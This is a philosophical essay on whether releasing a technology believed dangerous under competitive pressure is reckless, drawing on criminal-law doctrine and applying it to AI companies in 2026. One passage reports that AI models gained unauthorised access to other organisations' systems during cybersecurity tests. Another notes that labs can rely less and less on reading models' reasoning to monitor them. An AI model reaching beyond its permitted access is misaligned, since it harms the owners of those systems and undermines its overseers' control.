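# Moral Responsibility for Releasing a Technology One Believes Dangerous Under Competition

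## What has to be judged, and the terms for judging it

Organisations sometimes release a technology that they believe may do grave harm, and defend the decision by pointing to their competitors. AI companies are the main current example, but the problem is older than AI. Most of the thinking on it comes from moral philosophy, business ethics and the theory of criminal fault, which deals with the states of mind that make a person guilty.

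In the usual case, an organisation has a product that it thinks has a small chance of killing a large number of people. More work would make the product safer, but a rival is close behind, and the organisation expects the rival to release first if it waits. So it releases now. Critics call the decision reckless, and the organisation answers that it had no choice.

That exchange mixes four questions together. Was the release wrong, meaning that the organisation ought, all things considered, to have done something else? Was it reckless, which depends partly on what the organisation knew? Does the organisation have an excuse? How much blame does it deserve?

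Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A firm that overlooks an obvious defect in its product has acted wrongly, but on the standard account it has not acted recklessly, because it never noticed the risk. A manager who ships the defective product because someone is holding her family hostage knowingly does wrong, but most people would hesitate to blame her. Two firms can both be reckless without excuse, and one can still be far worse than the other.

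### Justification and excuse

The plea "We had no choice" can be either a justification or an excuse, as the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin noted in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). He illustrated the difference with a dropped tea-tray. If you say you dropped it because a scene was about to erupt and the crash would head it off, you are justifying the act as a sensible thing to do. If you say there was a wasp, you are offering an excuse. You accept that dropping the tray was bad, but claim it would be unfair to hold it against you in the ordinary way.

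In *Excuses, Moral and Legal*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff says, roughly, that someone with a justification has not acted against the balance of reasons, while someone with an excuse has, but in circumstances that make it unfair to condemn them. Duff adds that a person who offers an excuse such as duress still accepts responsibility, in the sense of having something to answer for. Pleas such as insanity are different because they amount to denying that there was a responsible agent. A company that blames competition is giving reasons that other people can examine, not denying that it was a responsible agent.

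Some acts are hard to classify as justified or merely excused. In *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, John Gardner imagines a fire engine driver who runs a red light while hurrying to a fire and causes a bad crash. The driver may have acted rightly, given the emergency, or only understandably, given the pressure. Gardner thinks the answer may depend on details such as how fast he was going. Competitive releases have the same ambiguity. "The rival's product would have killed more people" sounds like a justification, while "We would have gone bankrupt" sounds more like an excuse, and a spokesman can easily switch between them in a single paragraph.

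The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* explains that Gardner thought some justified acts are still wrong, though the usual view is that none are. If someone harms an innocent bystander because nothing else will prevent a greater harm to others, the bystander's right is overridden but does not disappear, so the bystander still has a complaint. Most of the people whom a dangerous product puts at risk are bystanders of this sort.

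### Recklessness, element by element

The best-known definition of recklessness comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, its drafters wrote the relevant section mainly for legislatures, hoping they would give up vague old terms like "maliciously" and "wickedly". Under the Code, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation.

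Conscious disregard means that the person is aware of the risk and goes ahead anyway. It does not require callousness, so a manager who worries about the risk for a week and then signs the order has still consciously disregarded it. A court can infer awareness from what the person knew and had experienced, even without a confession.

A risk of one or two in a hundred may still count as "substantial", as the Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Hall* (2000) shows. In 1997 Nathan Hall, a lift operator and former ski racer, was skiing straight down a slope at Vail, off-balance and out of control, when he flew off a knoll and hit another skier, Allen Cobb, who died of a head injury. Two lower courts refused to let a charge of reckless manslaughter go forward, and one of them reasoned that a risk of death is not substantial unless death is more likely than not. The Supreme Court rejected that test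 and held that a court has to weigh how likely the harm is together with how bad it would be. It sent Hall to trial even though a detective had testified that he knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers on that mountain in eleven years. The court set no minimum probability, so a small chance of an enormous harm could count as substantial, but the ruling does not settle whether any particular chance does.

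The risk must also be unjustifiable. A surgeon who knows that one patient in fifty dies during an operation is not reckless to perform it if it is the patient's best hope and the patient has agreed to it. Whether a risk is justifiable depends on the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the person at the time. Most of the argument about competitive releases is over justification, because the organisation rarely denies that there is a danger and instead claims that the risk was worth taking.

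Finally, criminal recklessness requires a gross deviation. The conduct must fall far short of the standard, so a slight misjudgement of where the balance lay is not enough. New Jersey's law copies the Code almost word for word, but measures the shortfall against a "reasonable" person, whereas the Code uses a "law-abiding" one (Justia, *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes*, 2022).

Philosophers generally use a simpler definition of recklessness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is reckless about an outcome if she is aware of a risk of it and running that risk is unjustified. This definition omits "substantial" and "gross", which suits moral judgement because a critic who is not deciding on criminal punishment can call a decision slightly reckless.

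### Intention, knowledge and negligence

On the usual test, a person intends a harm if causing it is one of her reasons for acting, which the Code calls acting "purposely". Organisations that release dangerous products almost never intend the disaster, because their plans would go just as well without it. The Code has a separate category, "knowingly", for someone who is practically certain that the harm will follow. At the other end of the scale, a negligent person was unaware of the risk but should have been, and her failure to notice it was a gross deviation from reasonable care.

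The legal theorist Kenneth Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, illustrates part of this scale with a cyclist who rides very fast on a path shared with pedestrians. The cyclist is more culpable for keeping up his speed if he thinks a collision very likely than if he thinks it merely possible. The example can be extended to intention, if he steers at someone, and to negligence, if it never occurs to him that people walk there. In Hall's case, the Colorado Court of Appeals (2002) records that the jury acquitted him of reckless manslaughter and convicted him of criminally negligent homicide. Most likely, the jurors were not sure he had been aware of a risk of death.

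Simons warns against treating the scale as a reliable measure of blame. He compares two manufacturers. One studies the safety of a design thoroughly and wrongly concludes that the benefits slightly outweigh the risks. The other does no research because it wants to rush the product to market. Although the careful firm knew more about the danger, Simons thinks it is less culpable, which seems right. Philosophers also dispute whether awareness should define recklessness.

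Simons points out that someone who expects to drive 700,000 miles over a lifetime can predict at least one accident that damages another person's property, even if she never drives badly. That does not make her guilty of knowingly destroying property. Similarly, a company with millions of customers can be nearly certain that its product will hurt somebody, but that alone is very little evidence of guilt. The releases considered here instead risk a single catastrophe that will probably not happen, so the natural charge is recklessness.

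### What moral judgement borrows from the law

Although the question here is moral, criminal law is a useful place to start. Austin recommended the law as a source-book for anyone studying excuses, second only to the dictionary, because courts face a constant stream of real cases, stranger than any a philosopher would invent, and must decide even the hard ones. He thought tort, the law of civil wrongs, a richer source than criminal law. Simons gives a reason closer to the present subject. Moral philosophers have spent much more effort on whether people are blameworthy than on how blameworthy they are, while criminal lawyers have had to grade offences.

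The borrowing from law has limits. Austin himself cautioned that a court must reach a black-or-white verdict under inherited headings. A release can be reckless, and so morally blameworthy, without breaking any law. Duff observes that a criminal defendant has nothing to answer for until the prosecution has proved the offence, whereas in ordinary life a person who breaks your vase owes you an explanation straight away, even if it was a pure accident. A company whose product has hurt someone likewise owes an explanation straight away, morally speaking. Outside the courtroom, as Gardner notes, justification and excuse also come in degrees. Competitive pressure might therefore reduce an organisation's blame without removing it, which is hard to express in a verdict of guilty or not guilty.

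Moral blame also does not require a completed harm. Manslaughter requires a death, so if Cobb had happened to stop a few yards higher up the slope, Hall could not have faced that charge, even though he would have been skiing in the same way. The law has some offences for creating danger, such as reckless endangerment, and some theorists want criminal responsibility to ignore outcomes altogether. Moral judgement can already largely ignore them. We can ask on the day of a release whether the people who approved it were reckless, and the answer does not change if ten years pass without harm.

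### Building and releasing

It is easy to talk about "developing" a dangerous technology as if that were one act. Building it and releasing it carry different risks. While a product stays inside the organisation, the main dangers are accident, theft, and the chance that competitors learn it can be done and copy it. A small number of people control access and can still shut the work down. Release puts the product in the hands of strangers, who will use it in ways that nobody tested, and it may be impossible to take back. (Partial release, to a few selected users, falls somewhere in between.)

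Building and releasing are also separate choices. An organisation can build something to study it or prepare defences against it, and then decline to sell it. It should also know more by the time it decides on release, because it has a working product to test, so ignorance that was forgivable at the start of a project may be much less forgivable at the end. A good reason for building is therefore not automatically a good reason for releasing. The appeal to rivals also needs stating separately for each choice, because "someone else would have built it" and "someone else would have released it" are different predictions, and one can be true while the other is false.

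Once a product is built and a worse one is on the way, release may be the least bad thing an organisation can do, even if it should never have started work on the product. Justifying the release would not reduce its blame for starting.

### Company A

An invented case makes the arguments easier to test. Company A has built a product and must decide whether to release it now.

- If it releases now, there is a 2% chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people.
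- Three months' more work would cut that chance to 0.5%.
- The product would save 2 lives a month.
- A rival's version carries a 4% chance of the same disaster.

Real organisations seldom have figures this clear, and their staff may disagree about them, so the judgement has to begin with what Company A believed about the risk. The next questions are whether recklessness consists in awareness of a risk or in indifference to the people exposed to it, and whether a company that sincerely cares about those people can still be reckless towards them. The danger then has to be weighed against the benefits, and the claim that the rival would do the same or worse has to be tested as a possible justification. Excuses come after that, because they matter only if the release was wrong. The remaining questions are what the company owes the people it has put at risk if it goes ahead, and how much of the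 responsibility belongs to its leaders, its staff, its investors, the rival, and the governments that let the race go on.

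## Finding out what the organisation believed about the risk

Somebody must have made Company A's 2% estimate. Perhaps the head of safety put it in a memo, the chief executive privately thinks the risk is nearer 0.1%, and one director never opened the memo. If the disaster happens, critics will say the company knew. Whether they are right matters because, on the standard account, recklessness requires awareness of the risk.

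### Whether a company can believe anything

Philosophers disagree about whether companies have beliefs. Eliminativists, as Stoutland (2008) describes them, hold that there are no social agents and that talk about what a company believes applies only to individual people. Reductionists allow that a company has beliefs but define them in terms of what its members believe and do. Others think no such definition will work. The dispute extends to blame. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, one side holds that only human beings can be morally responsible, and the other holds that a corporation can be responsible independently of its members.

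Christian List and Philip Pettit are the best-known defenders of the idea that groups can be agents, meaning that an organisation's procedures can let it form judgements and act on them as one agent. In their view, people form a group agent because of how they are organised, without any separate group mind. *Collective Wisdom*, an essay on how groups combine their members' judgements, contrasts a central bank's monetary policy committee with a random crowd of pedestrians. Only the committee has a procedure for reaching a joint view. A company with a board, minutes and a sign-off process is much more like the committee.

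The simplest rule is that a company believes whatever most of its directors believe, but this rule can give the company inconsistent beliefs. Suppose Company A's three directors vote on whether the hazard is serious, whether the safeguards are insufficient, and whether release is dangerous. All three accept that release is dangerous if and only if the hazard is serious and the safeguards are insufficient.

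| | The hazard is serious | The safeguards are insufficient | Release is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of this board accepts each premise, but most members reject the conclusion that follows from the premises together, even though nobody has made a logical mistake. List describes the same pattern with three judges deciding a case.

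List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with another rule does not help. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent judgements if it must cope with any consistent set of opinions, give every director equal weight, and treat all propositions alike, so that its verdict on each depends only on the votes for that one. With three directors the proof is short, because only the number of votes can matter. Suppose two votes are enough for the board to accept a proposition. The board then accepts both premises, so it must also accept the conclusion, which has one vote. But if one vote is enough, it must also accept Director 3's view that the hazard is not serious, which contradicts the premise that it is. Now suppose two votes are not enough. The board cannot accept that the hazard is serious, so it must accept that it is not, which has one vote. One vote is then enough for the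 conclusion too, so the board inconsistently holds that release is dangerous and that the hazard is not serious.

So the board must either vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, or vote only on the conclusion. If it votes on the premises, the company believes that release is dangerous although two of its three directors think otherwise. If it votes only on the conclusion, the company believes that release is not dangerous but has no agreed reason for thinking so. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* describes the reverse case. Three judges must grant a retrial if there was either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds the first, another finds the second, and the third finds neither, so a majority favours a retrial while a majority rejects each ground for it. Directors who each fear a different disaster could likewise mostly agree that the product is dangerous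 without agreeing on why.

Sceptics doubt that the voting problem shows that groups have minds of their own. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test that found no gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, and concludes that the problem concerns how to design institutions, not whether group minds exist. Directors can also vote strategically. If the board votes on premises, Director 2's honest vote that the hazard is serious helps to produce a conclusion she rejects. She can change the result by voting No on the hazard, and the minutes will then record a company belief based on her insincere vote.

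A reader can judge a release without settling whether a company can really have beliefs. A written risk assessment may go on guiding a company's decisions after everyone who worked on it has left, and it seems natural to call that the company's belief. But "the company knew that release was dangerous" is true of this board if it votes separately on the hazard and the safeguards, and false if it votes directly on whether release is dangerous. The directors' opinions are the same in both cases, so the claim depends too heavily on the voting procedure. A critic does better to state what the record supports, which is that two directors thought the hazard serious, two thought the safeguards insufficient, and one thought both.

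Recklessness requires only awareness of a risk, and a yes-or-no vote can conceal that awareness. Suppose Director 2 is certain that the hazard is serious and 90% sure that the safeguards are good enough. She reasonably votes No on whether the release is dangerous, but she is still aware of a one-in-ten chance that it is. A board could therefore vote that the release is not dangerous even though every director is aware of the risk.

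### What courts count as a company's knowledge

Courts have had to attribute knowledge to companies even though philosophers have not settled when a company knows something. One method is to look at senior officers. English courts traditionally looked for a "directing mind", a person senior enough for his state of mind to count as the company's. The *Model Penal Code* similarly makes a company liable for many crimes only if its board or a "high managerial agent" committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated them.

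The *Herald of Free Enterprise* case exposed the weakness of this method. The *Herald*, a car ferry, capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Captains in the fleet had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers had turned them down. The manslaughter prosecution of the operator, P&O European Ferries, collapsed in 1990 because the evidence did not show that anyone senior enough to count as the company was personally guilty. The judge would not add together the failings of several people. Under a test like this, a large company with many layers of management is harder to convict than a small firm whose owner does everything, and directors have some reason to keep bad news away from the boardroom. (Parliament changed the test for corporate manslaughter in 2007, so that juries now look at how senior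 management organised the company's activities.)

The other method is to pool what the employees know. In 1987 a US appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. A customer had repeatedly taken out more than $10,000 at a time by handing a teller several cheques, each for less than that. The trial judge had told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank counted as knowing both.

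Pooling stops a company from escaping blame by dividing up its information, but it can also attribute to the company a belief that nobody held. On Company A's board, Director 2 thinks the hazard is serious and Director 3 thinks the safeguards are insufficient. Pooling combines those two views and ignores the reassuring half of what each director thinks, so the board is said to believe that release is dangerous, a conclusion both directors reject. Pooling makes more sense for plain facts. If one engineer knows that a valve sticks and another knows that the alarm is disconnected, both pieces of information are true and somebody should have put them together. When colleagues disagree about a risk, at least one of them is wrong, and combining their opinions does not produce knowledge. American courts have also become wary of pooling. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to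 let it prove that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims.

People inside AI companies disagree mostly about judgement, so the senior-officer method fits these companies better, provided the critic also asks what kept information from reaching senior officers.

### Choosing not to find out

A company may also lack knowledge because it deliberately avoided acquiring it. The law calls this wilful ignorance or wilful blindness, and often treats it as knowledge. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it is not. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires deliberate steps to avoid confirming a fact, as well as a belief that the fact is highly probable. It found both in the case of a Hong Kong company that had copied a rival's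 deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying.

The doctrine is usually unnecessary for proving recklessness. A manager who cancels a safety test because she fears the result already suspects a risk, and recklessness requires no more awareness than that. The doctrine matters when a critic wants to make the stronger claim that she should be treated as if she knew.

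The hard case is a company that has arranged for suspicions never to reach its leaders, for example by telling safety staff to report only to the lawyers or never to report in writing. The chief executive may then suspect nothing at the time of release. But whoever set up the arrangement probably had a reason, and the critic should ask what that person suspected when they did so. If nobody ever suspected anything, the charge is reduced to negligence, although Simons's example of the two manufacturers suggested that a firm that never looked for the risk can be more culpable than one that looked hard and misjudged it.

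A missing test does not always show wilful ignorance, since no company can run every test. It counts against the company if the test was cheap and standard, or if the company had run it on earlier products and stopped. The company's motive also matters. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had withheld its latest model from the UK government's AI testing institute. In a BBC article republished by Nairobi Law Monthly, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence attributed the reported decision to American reluctance to cooperate with allies. If he is right, Anthropic did not withhold the model out of fear of what the tests would find.

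Anthropic has at other times invited outside scrutiny, which makes it harder to claim ignorance of a risk. It gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, non-public material about its February 2026 risk report, in which it had called one kind of catastrophic risk very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support that finding. METR did not show that the risk was high, but a company that has received such a review can no longer treat its own estimate as unchallenged.

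### What people at AI companies have said

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the company's website about alignment, the work of getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. He wrote that no lab had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Pachocki, 2026). Scaling means training models with ever more computing power.

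He introduced that claim with "I believe" but wrote "OpenAI will" when he made commitments for the company, so the claim is his own rather than OpenAI's. Still, he is OpenAI's most senior scientist and was writing on its site, so the company could hardly say later that it was unaware of the idea.

The claim is also mostly about the future. OpenAI had released its GPT-6 Astra model three days before, and Pachocki called Astra significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. His warning bears more directly on a model far more powerful than Astra. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI had begun training it on 28 August. But part of the essay concerns existing models. One of OpenAI's main ways of checking on them is to read the reasoning they write out as they work, and Pachocki said OpenAI could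 rely on this less and less.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of a colleague who had just resigned in protest. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). By writing "we", he attributed the general fear to his colleagues too, but the number is his own. In the same post, according to the BBC article, he called the risk from existing models low and said he was worried that the technology might soon improve itself to the point of threatening humanity.

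In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios that there was a 25% chance things would go "really, really badly", according to its later article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, October 2026) put Amodei's estimate at 10% to 25% and described it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. These claims differ, because things could go very badly without everyone dying. In both versions, the estimate is Amodei's own and covers the future of AI as a whole, including what his competitors build. Under the senior-officer method, his belief would probably count as Anthropic's, while Hubinger's probably would not, even though Hubinger's job is to study this problem.

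Anthropic's official view of its own models is much milder. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It rated the risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research similarly low, but said it was "less confident" of this than before. These ratings are better evidence than Amodei's 25% for judging the release of an existing model, because they are the company's own assessment and concern models it had built. But "low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and for a disaster on this scale those probabilities call for very different decisions.

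Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale, published that October, is also a company statement, and American law requires the chief executive and a majority of the directors to sign such a filing. In it, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages. Most describe possible events without giving probabilities, but some describe events that had already happened. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) notes, for example, that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

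This evidence supports the claim that by the autumn of 2026 senior people at both companies believed the course they were on could end in catastrophe, but not the claim that Anthropic sold a product it thought had a 25% chance of killing everyone.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some people suspect that the warnings are advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's post this way. The post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The suspicion is reasonable because, as the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out at the time, technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

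Marketing does not explain the whole record well, though. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI did not exist yet and he had no AI product to sell. He then softened his tone as the company grew, whereas someone using fear as marketing would have done the reverse. The heads of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, who also had AI to sell, mostly played down the danger in the years after ChatGPT appeared. The fear also extends beyond a few companies' spokesmen. Nolan notes that in a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on human extinction or something similarly severe. Marketing also does not easily explain why Hubinger announced that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

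The prospectus is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. Fear of being sued for misleading investors discourages a company from making things up, but it also encourages its lawyers to list every danger they can think of, because investors find it harder to sue over a risk the company disclosed. The warnings show that Anthropic had considered the possibility, but they are little evidence of how likely anyone thought it was.

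Public statements may even understate the fear. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes the resignation post that Hubinger endorsed, in which Jacob Coxon wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and "express fear privately". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team and stressed that he was speaking only for himself, said that more senior employees were more concerned. This evidence is second-hand, and Coxon was trying to make a case. Messages that executives sent one another before a release would be far better evidence, but outsiders seldom see them without a lawsuit.

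Coxon and Marks both report that staff keep working on the technology because they expect less responsible rivals to carry on without them. Whether or not that is a good reason, it explains how someone could believe the technology is dangerous and still work on it, despite the common objection that anyone who really believed this would stop.

Having a motive to say something does not show that the speaker disbelieves it, since people often say what they think when it also helps them sell. The theory that the companies' warnings were marketing would also be an awkward defence for them, because using it to deny awareness of the risk would mean admitting that they had frightened the public for money.

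### When nobody is sure of the probability

The estimates are rough, and some people reject them altogether. Newport disputes the extinction claims in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A company might therefore say that it had heard many guesses but was never really aware of a risk.

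That defence fails, because someone can be aware of a risk without putting a number on it. Nathan Hall could have been aware that he might hit someone on the slope at Vail without calculating the odds. Suppose Company A's staff cannot settle on 2%, and their estimates run from 0.1% to 5%. With 1,000 lives at stake, the expected number of deaths is between 1 and 50. Where the true figure falls in that range might decide whether the release was justified, but the company was aware of a risk either way. Vagueness helps the company only if the range goes down to practically nothing and the people who approved the release sincerely believed that the true figure was at that end.

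Suppose a company's head of safety puts the risk at 10%, and its chief executive thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she is right and a four-in-five chance that there is no risk. He may describe himself as a sceptic, but his own overall estimate is still 2%, one-fifth of 10%. He would be unaware of the risk only if he gave her view no weight at all, and then it would be fair to ask what he knew that she did not.

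The charge that someone was aware of a risk is weaker if the risk they had in mind does not match the decision being judged. Simons's driver can be almost certain of damaging somebody's property over 700,000 miles without thinking any particular trip dangerous. An executive can likewise think that AI has a 25% chance of ending very badly and that next week's release adds almost nothing to that risk. He may be wrong about the release, especially if he expects each model to help build a more dangerous successor. But to show that he was aware of the risk in that release, a critic needs evidence of what he believed about that model when he approved it.

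## What makes risk-taking reckless: awareness or indifference

Company A's records may show that it knew about the 2% risk. On the standard account, this awareness is what separates recklessness from negligence, but it is less obvious why it should. Some philosophers think the real fault is caring too little about other people, and that a person can care so little that he never notices the danger he is creating.

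Much of this dispute concerns people who missed a risk, but it also matters for companies that publish warnings about their own products. To decide whether an unaware person can be reckless, philosophers have had to explain what is bad about recklessness, and their answers lead to different judgements of companies that knew the risk.

### Awareness and choice

On the standard account, recklessness is more culpable than negligence, other things being equal. Criminal lawyers usually also presume that a serious offence should require at least recklessness, though they allow exceptions where something as important as life is at stake.

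Duff sets out the usual defence of this view in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990) before attacking it. The defence is that people are responsible for what they choose to do, and they can choose only what they believe they are doing. Someone who aims at a harm, or is sure it will follow, chooses the harm. Someone who knows it might follow chooses to risk it, which is less bad. Someone who never notices the danger chooses neither the harm nor the risk, and her fault is at most that she failed to choose to be careful.

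On this account, an agent's own opinion that the risk was worth taking does not protect her. A court looks at the risk she believed she was running and then applies its own standard of what is reasonable. In one English case, a martial arts expert, Shimmen, aimed a kick near a shop window to impress his friends and broke it. He claimed to have "eliminated as much risk as possible" by planning to miss by two inches instead of two millimetres. As Duff points out, he thereby conceded that he knew some risk remained, and showing off is not a good enough reason to run even a slight risk with someone else's window. A company that says it has made its product as safe as it could is in the same position. It knows about whatever risk is left and needs a good enough reason for taking it.

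For about twenty years English judges used a test of recklessness that did not require awareness of the risk. In *Caldwell* (1981), a drunk man with a grudge had set fire to a hotel, and the House of Lords held that a person is reckless if he creates an obvious risk without giving it any thought. Judges then applied the test to a fourteen-year-old girl of limited intelligence who had burned down a shed by lighting white spirit. They reluctantly found her reckless because an ordinary prudent person would have appreciated the danger, even though she would not have done so if she had thought about it. In 2003 the House of Lords brought back the requirement of awareness. Lord Bingham wrote that a person who truly does not see a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but that neither failing should expose him to conviction for a serious crime.

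### Practical indifference

Duff also thinks the *Caldwell* test was too harsh, but he would replace it with a test of practical indifference instead of awareness. On his 1990 account, an agent is reckless if her conduct displays a seriously culpable indifference to the interests it threatens. He does not mean a feeling. A person is practically indifferent to other people's safety if she gives it too little weight in what she does, and her actions can reveal this whatever is passing through her mind. (Whether real concern for the victims can defeat the charge is a further question.)

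He treats awareness in a similar way. A driver who slows down for a bend knows the bend is there, although she does not say so to herself. This shows in how she drives and in what would surprise her. Likewise, an executive who has read the safety memo is still aware of the risk on the morning of the release, even if he is thinking about the press conference.

Knowingly running an unreasonable risk is the clearest way to display practical indifference, but Duff argues that failing to notice a risk can display it too. In a Scottish case, a robber called Miller killed his victim by hitting him hard on the head with a piece of wood. Perhaps Miller was so intent on the robbery that it never occurred to him that the blow might kill. If so, Duff says, he missed the risk because the man's life meant nothing to him, and he is no better than a robber who noticed the risk and struck anyway. Duff compares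 him to a bridegroom who misses his wedding because he is in the pub and has forgotten about it. The bride will think forgetting at least as bad as deciding not to come, because a man who cared about her could not have forgotten.

Duff makes a similar argument about a man who forces sex on a woman in the mistaken belief that she consents. If she is plainly refusing, and he believes otherwise because her husband told him that she would only pretend to resist, the mistake itself shows contempt for her right to decide. English courts used to acquit a man who honestly held such a belief, however unreasonable. The law now requires the belief to be reasonable.

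Other people miss obvious risks without being indifferent. A sailor named Faulkner went to steal rum from his ship's store, lit a match to see, and burned the ship. Duff calls him grossly negligent but not reckless, partly because Faulkner also endangered his own life, which makes it easier to believe that he simply didn't think of the risk. Duff suggests that a jury should ask whether anything but indifference could explain why someone who acted this way missed the risk. There is no other plausible explanation in Miller's case, but there may be one in Caldwell's, since he meant to damage a building and not to hurt anyone.

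Indifference is therefore easier to prove when the danger is closely connected to what the agent is trying to do. Miller was already attacking a man's body. A company that sells software is not attacking anybody, so its failure to notice a danger is weaker evidence of its attitude to the victims. A critic would have to rely on how obvious the danger was and how long the company overlooked it. Duff similarly says that a distracted father may miss a sudden change in his child's health, but that a father who overlooks an obvious, lasting illness probably does not care enough.

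The test is also more lenient towards some people who were aware of a risk. Duff imagines a man repairing a roof who throws debris over the edge, knowing that he might hit a passer-by but thinking it unlikely. On the standard account he is reckless, because he knowingly takes an unreasonable risk. Duff calls him "consciously negligent" and thinks it harsh to convict him of the same offence as someone who expects to injure a person. On this view, a person can be reckless without being aware of a risk, and awareness is not always enough for the most serious kind of recklessness.

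### Endorsing a risk

Duff (2019) argues in *Two Models of Criminal Fault* that the standard definition of recklessness puts people with quite different faults into a single category. He borrows a distinction from German law, which has no separate category of recklessness and divides fault into intention and negligence, each wider than its English counterpart. Intention includes *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees that harm may follow and accepts it. Negligence includes cases in which a person foresees the harm but trusts that it will not happen. Of two people whom an English court would call reckless, German law can therefore treat one as acting intentionally and the other as negligent. The difference can decide whether there is any crime, since damaging property is an offence in Germany only if the person did it intentionally, in this wide sense.

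It is hard to know whether someone accepted a harm or trusted that it would not happen. In 1988 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a man who knew he was HIV positive and had been warned about infection, but had unprotected sex without warning his partners. The court held that a judge could convict him of attempting to cause bodily harm only after finding both that he foresaw infection and that he accepted it. The judge could consider his character, his past and the seriousness of the risk as evidence. *Two Models of Criminal Fault* records the worry that judges will convict people for bad character or for running a high risk, when officially these are only evidence of a person's state of mind. Simons calls acceptance a notoriously vague and controversial criterion.

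In Duff's adaptation, a reckless agent endorses a risk, meaning that he accepts it as worth taking for the sake of his aim. A merely negligent agent has not endorsed the risk, because she did not notice it, and it pains her to find out. This much would fit the German rule, which requires awareness for *dolus eventualis*, but Duff claims that an unaware agent can also endorse a risk. He gives the example of a violent attacker who does not realise that he might kill, because the victim's life is so unimportant in his reasoning that he could easily overlook it.

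### Greenberg's reply

The philosopher Alexander Greenberg replied in 2023 that nobody can endorse a risk without noticing it. His argument has three premises.

1. The fact that an act carries a risk is a reason against doing it, and to endorse the risk is to respond to that reason, by going ahead regardless.
2. To respond to a reason, a person must be aware of the fact that constitutes it.
3. An agent who has not noticed a risk is not aware of it.

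It follows that an agent who has not noticed a risk cannot endorse it.

Greenberg defends the second premise with an example about hammering. If your hammering might break through a neighbour's wall, that is a reason to stop. Stopping because you are tired or because the doorbell rings would keep the wall just as safe, but you stop because of the danger to the wall only if you know about it. The awareness required is modest. A dog can chase a cat without any idea of what a reason is, so long as it is aware of the cat, and a driver can change gear for a roundabout without consciously thinking about it. Duff therefore cannot reply that violent people seldom stop to think, because the awareness Greenberg requires does not depend on conscious thought.

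Greenberg thinks that Duff confuses caring too little about others in general with accepting a particular harm or risk to them. When a man tells an embarrassing story about his partner and does not notice her discomfort, this may show that he cares too little about her feelings in general, but it does not mean that he accepted her discomfort on this occasion for the sake of a laugh. Similarly, Miller's blow may show that he cared too little about human life, but not that he accepted this particular risk of death.

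Duff might answer that the attacker would have endorsed the risk if he had noticed it. That may be true, and it reflects badly on his character, but it does not mean that he endorsed the risk, just as a person who would have taken a bribe if offered one has not actually taken one.

A footnote in *Two Models of Criminal Fault* suggests a better answer. Duff remarks that someone who is indifferent enough may not see a harm as a "price" at all, because it does not strike him as any reason against what he is doing. A robber who knows that his blow might kill and is completely unmoved must be reckless on any sensible account, yet it is odd to say that he responded to the reason against striking. Greenberg can point out that people, like the dog, may respond to a fact without recognising it as a reason. But the dog runs because of the cat, whereas the risk has no effect on what the robber does.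 If Duff's account covers this robber, then endorsing a risk is not always a way of responding to a reason, and the first premise is false.

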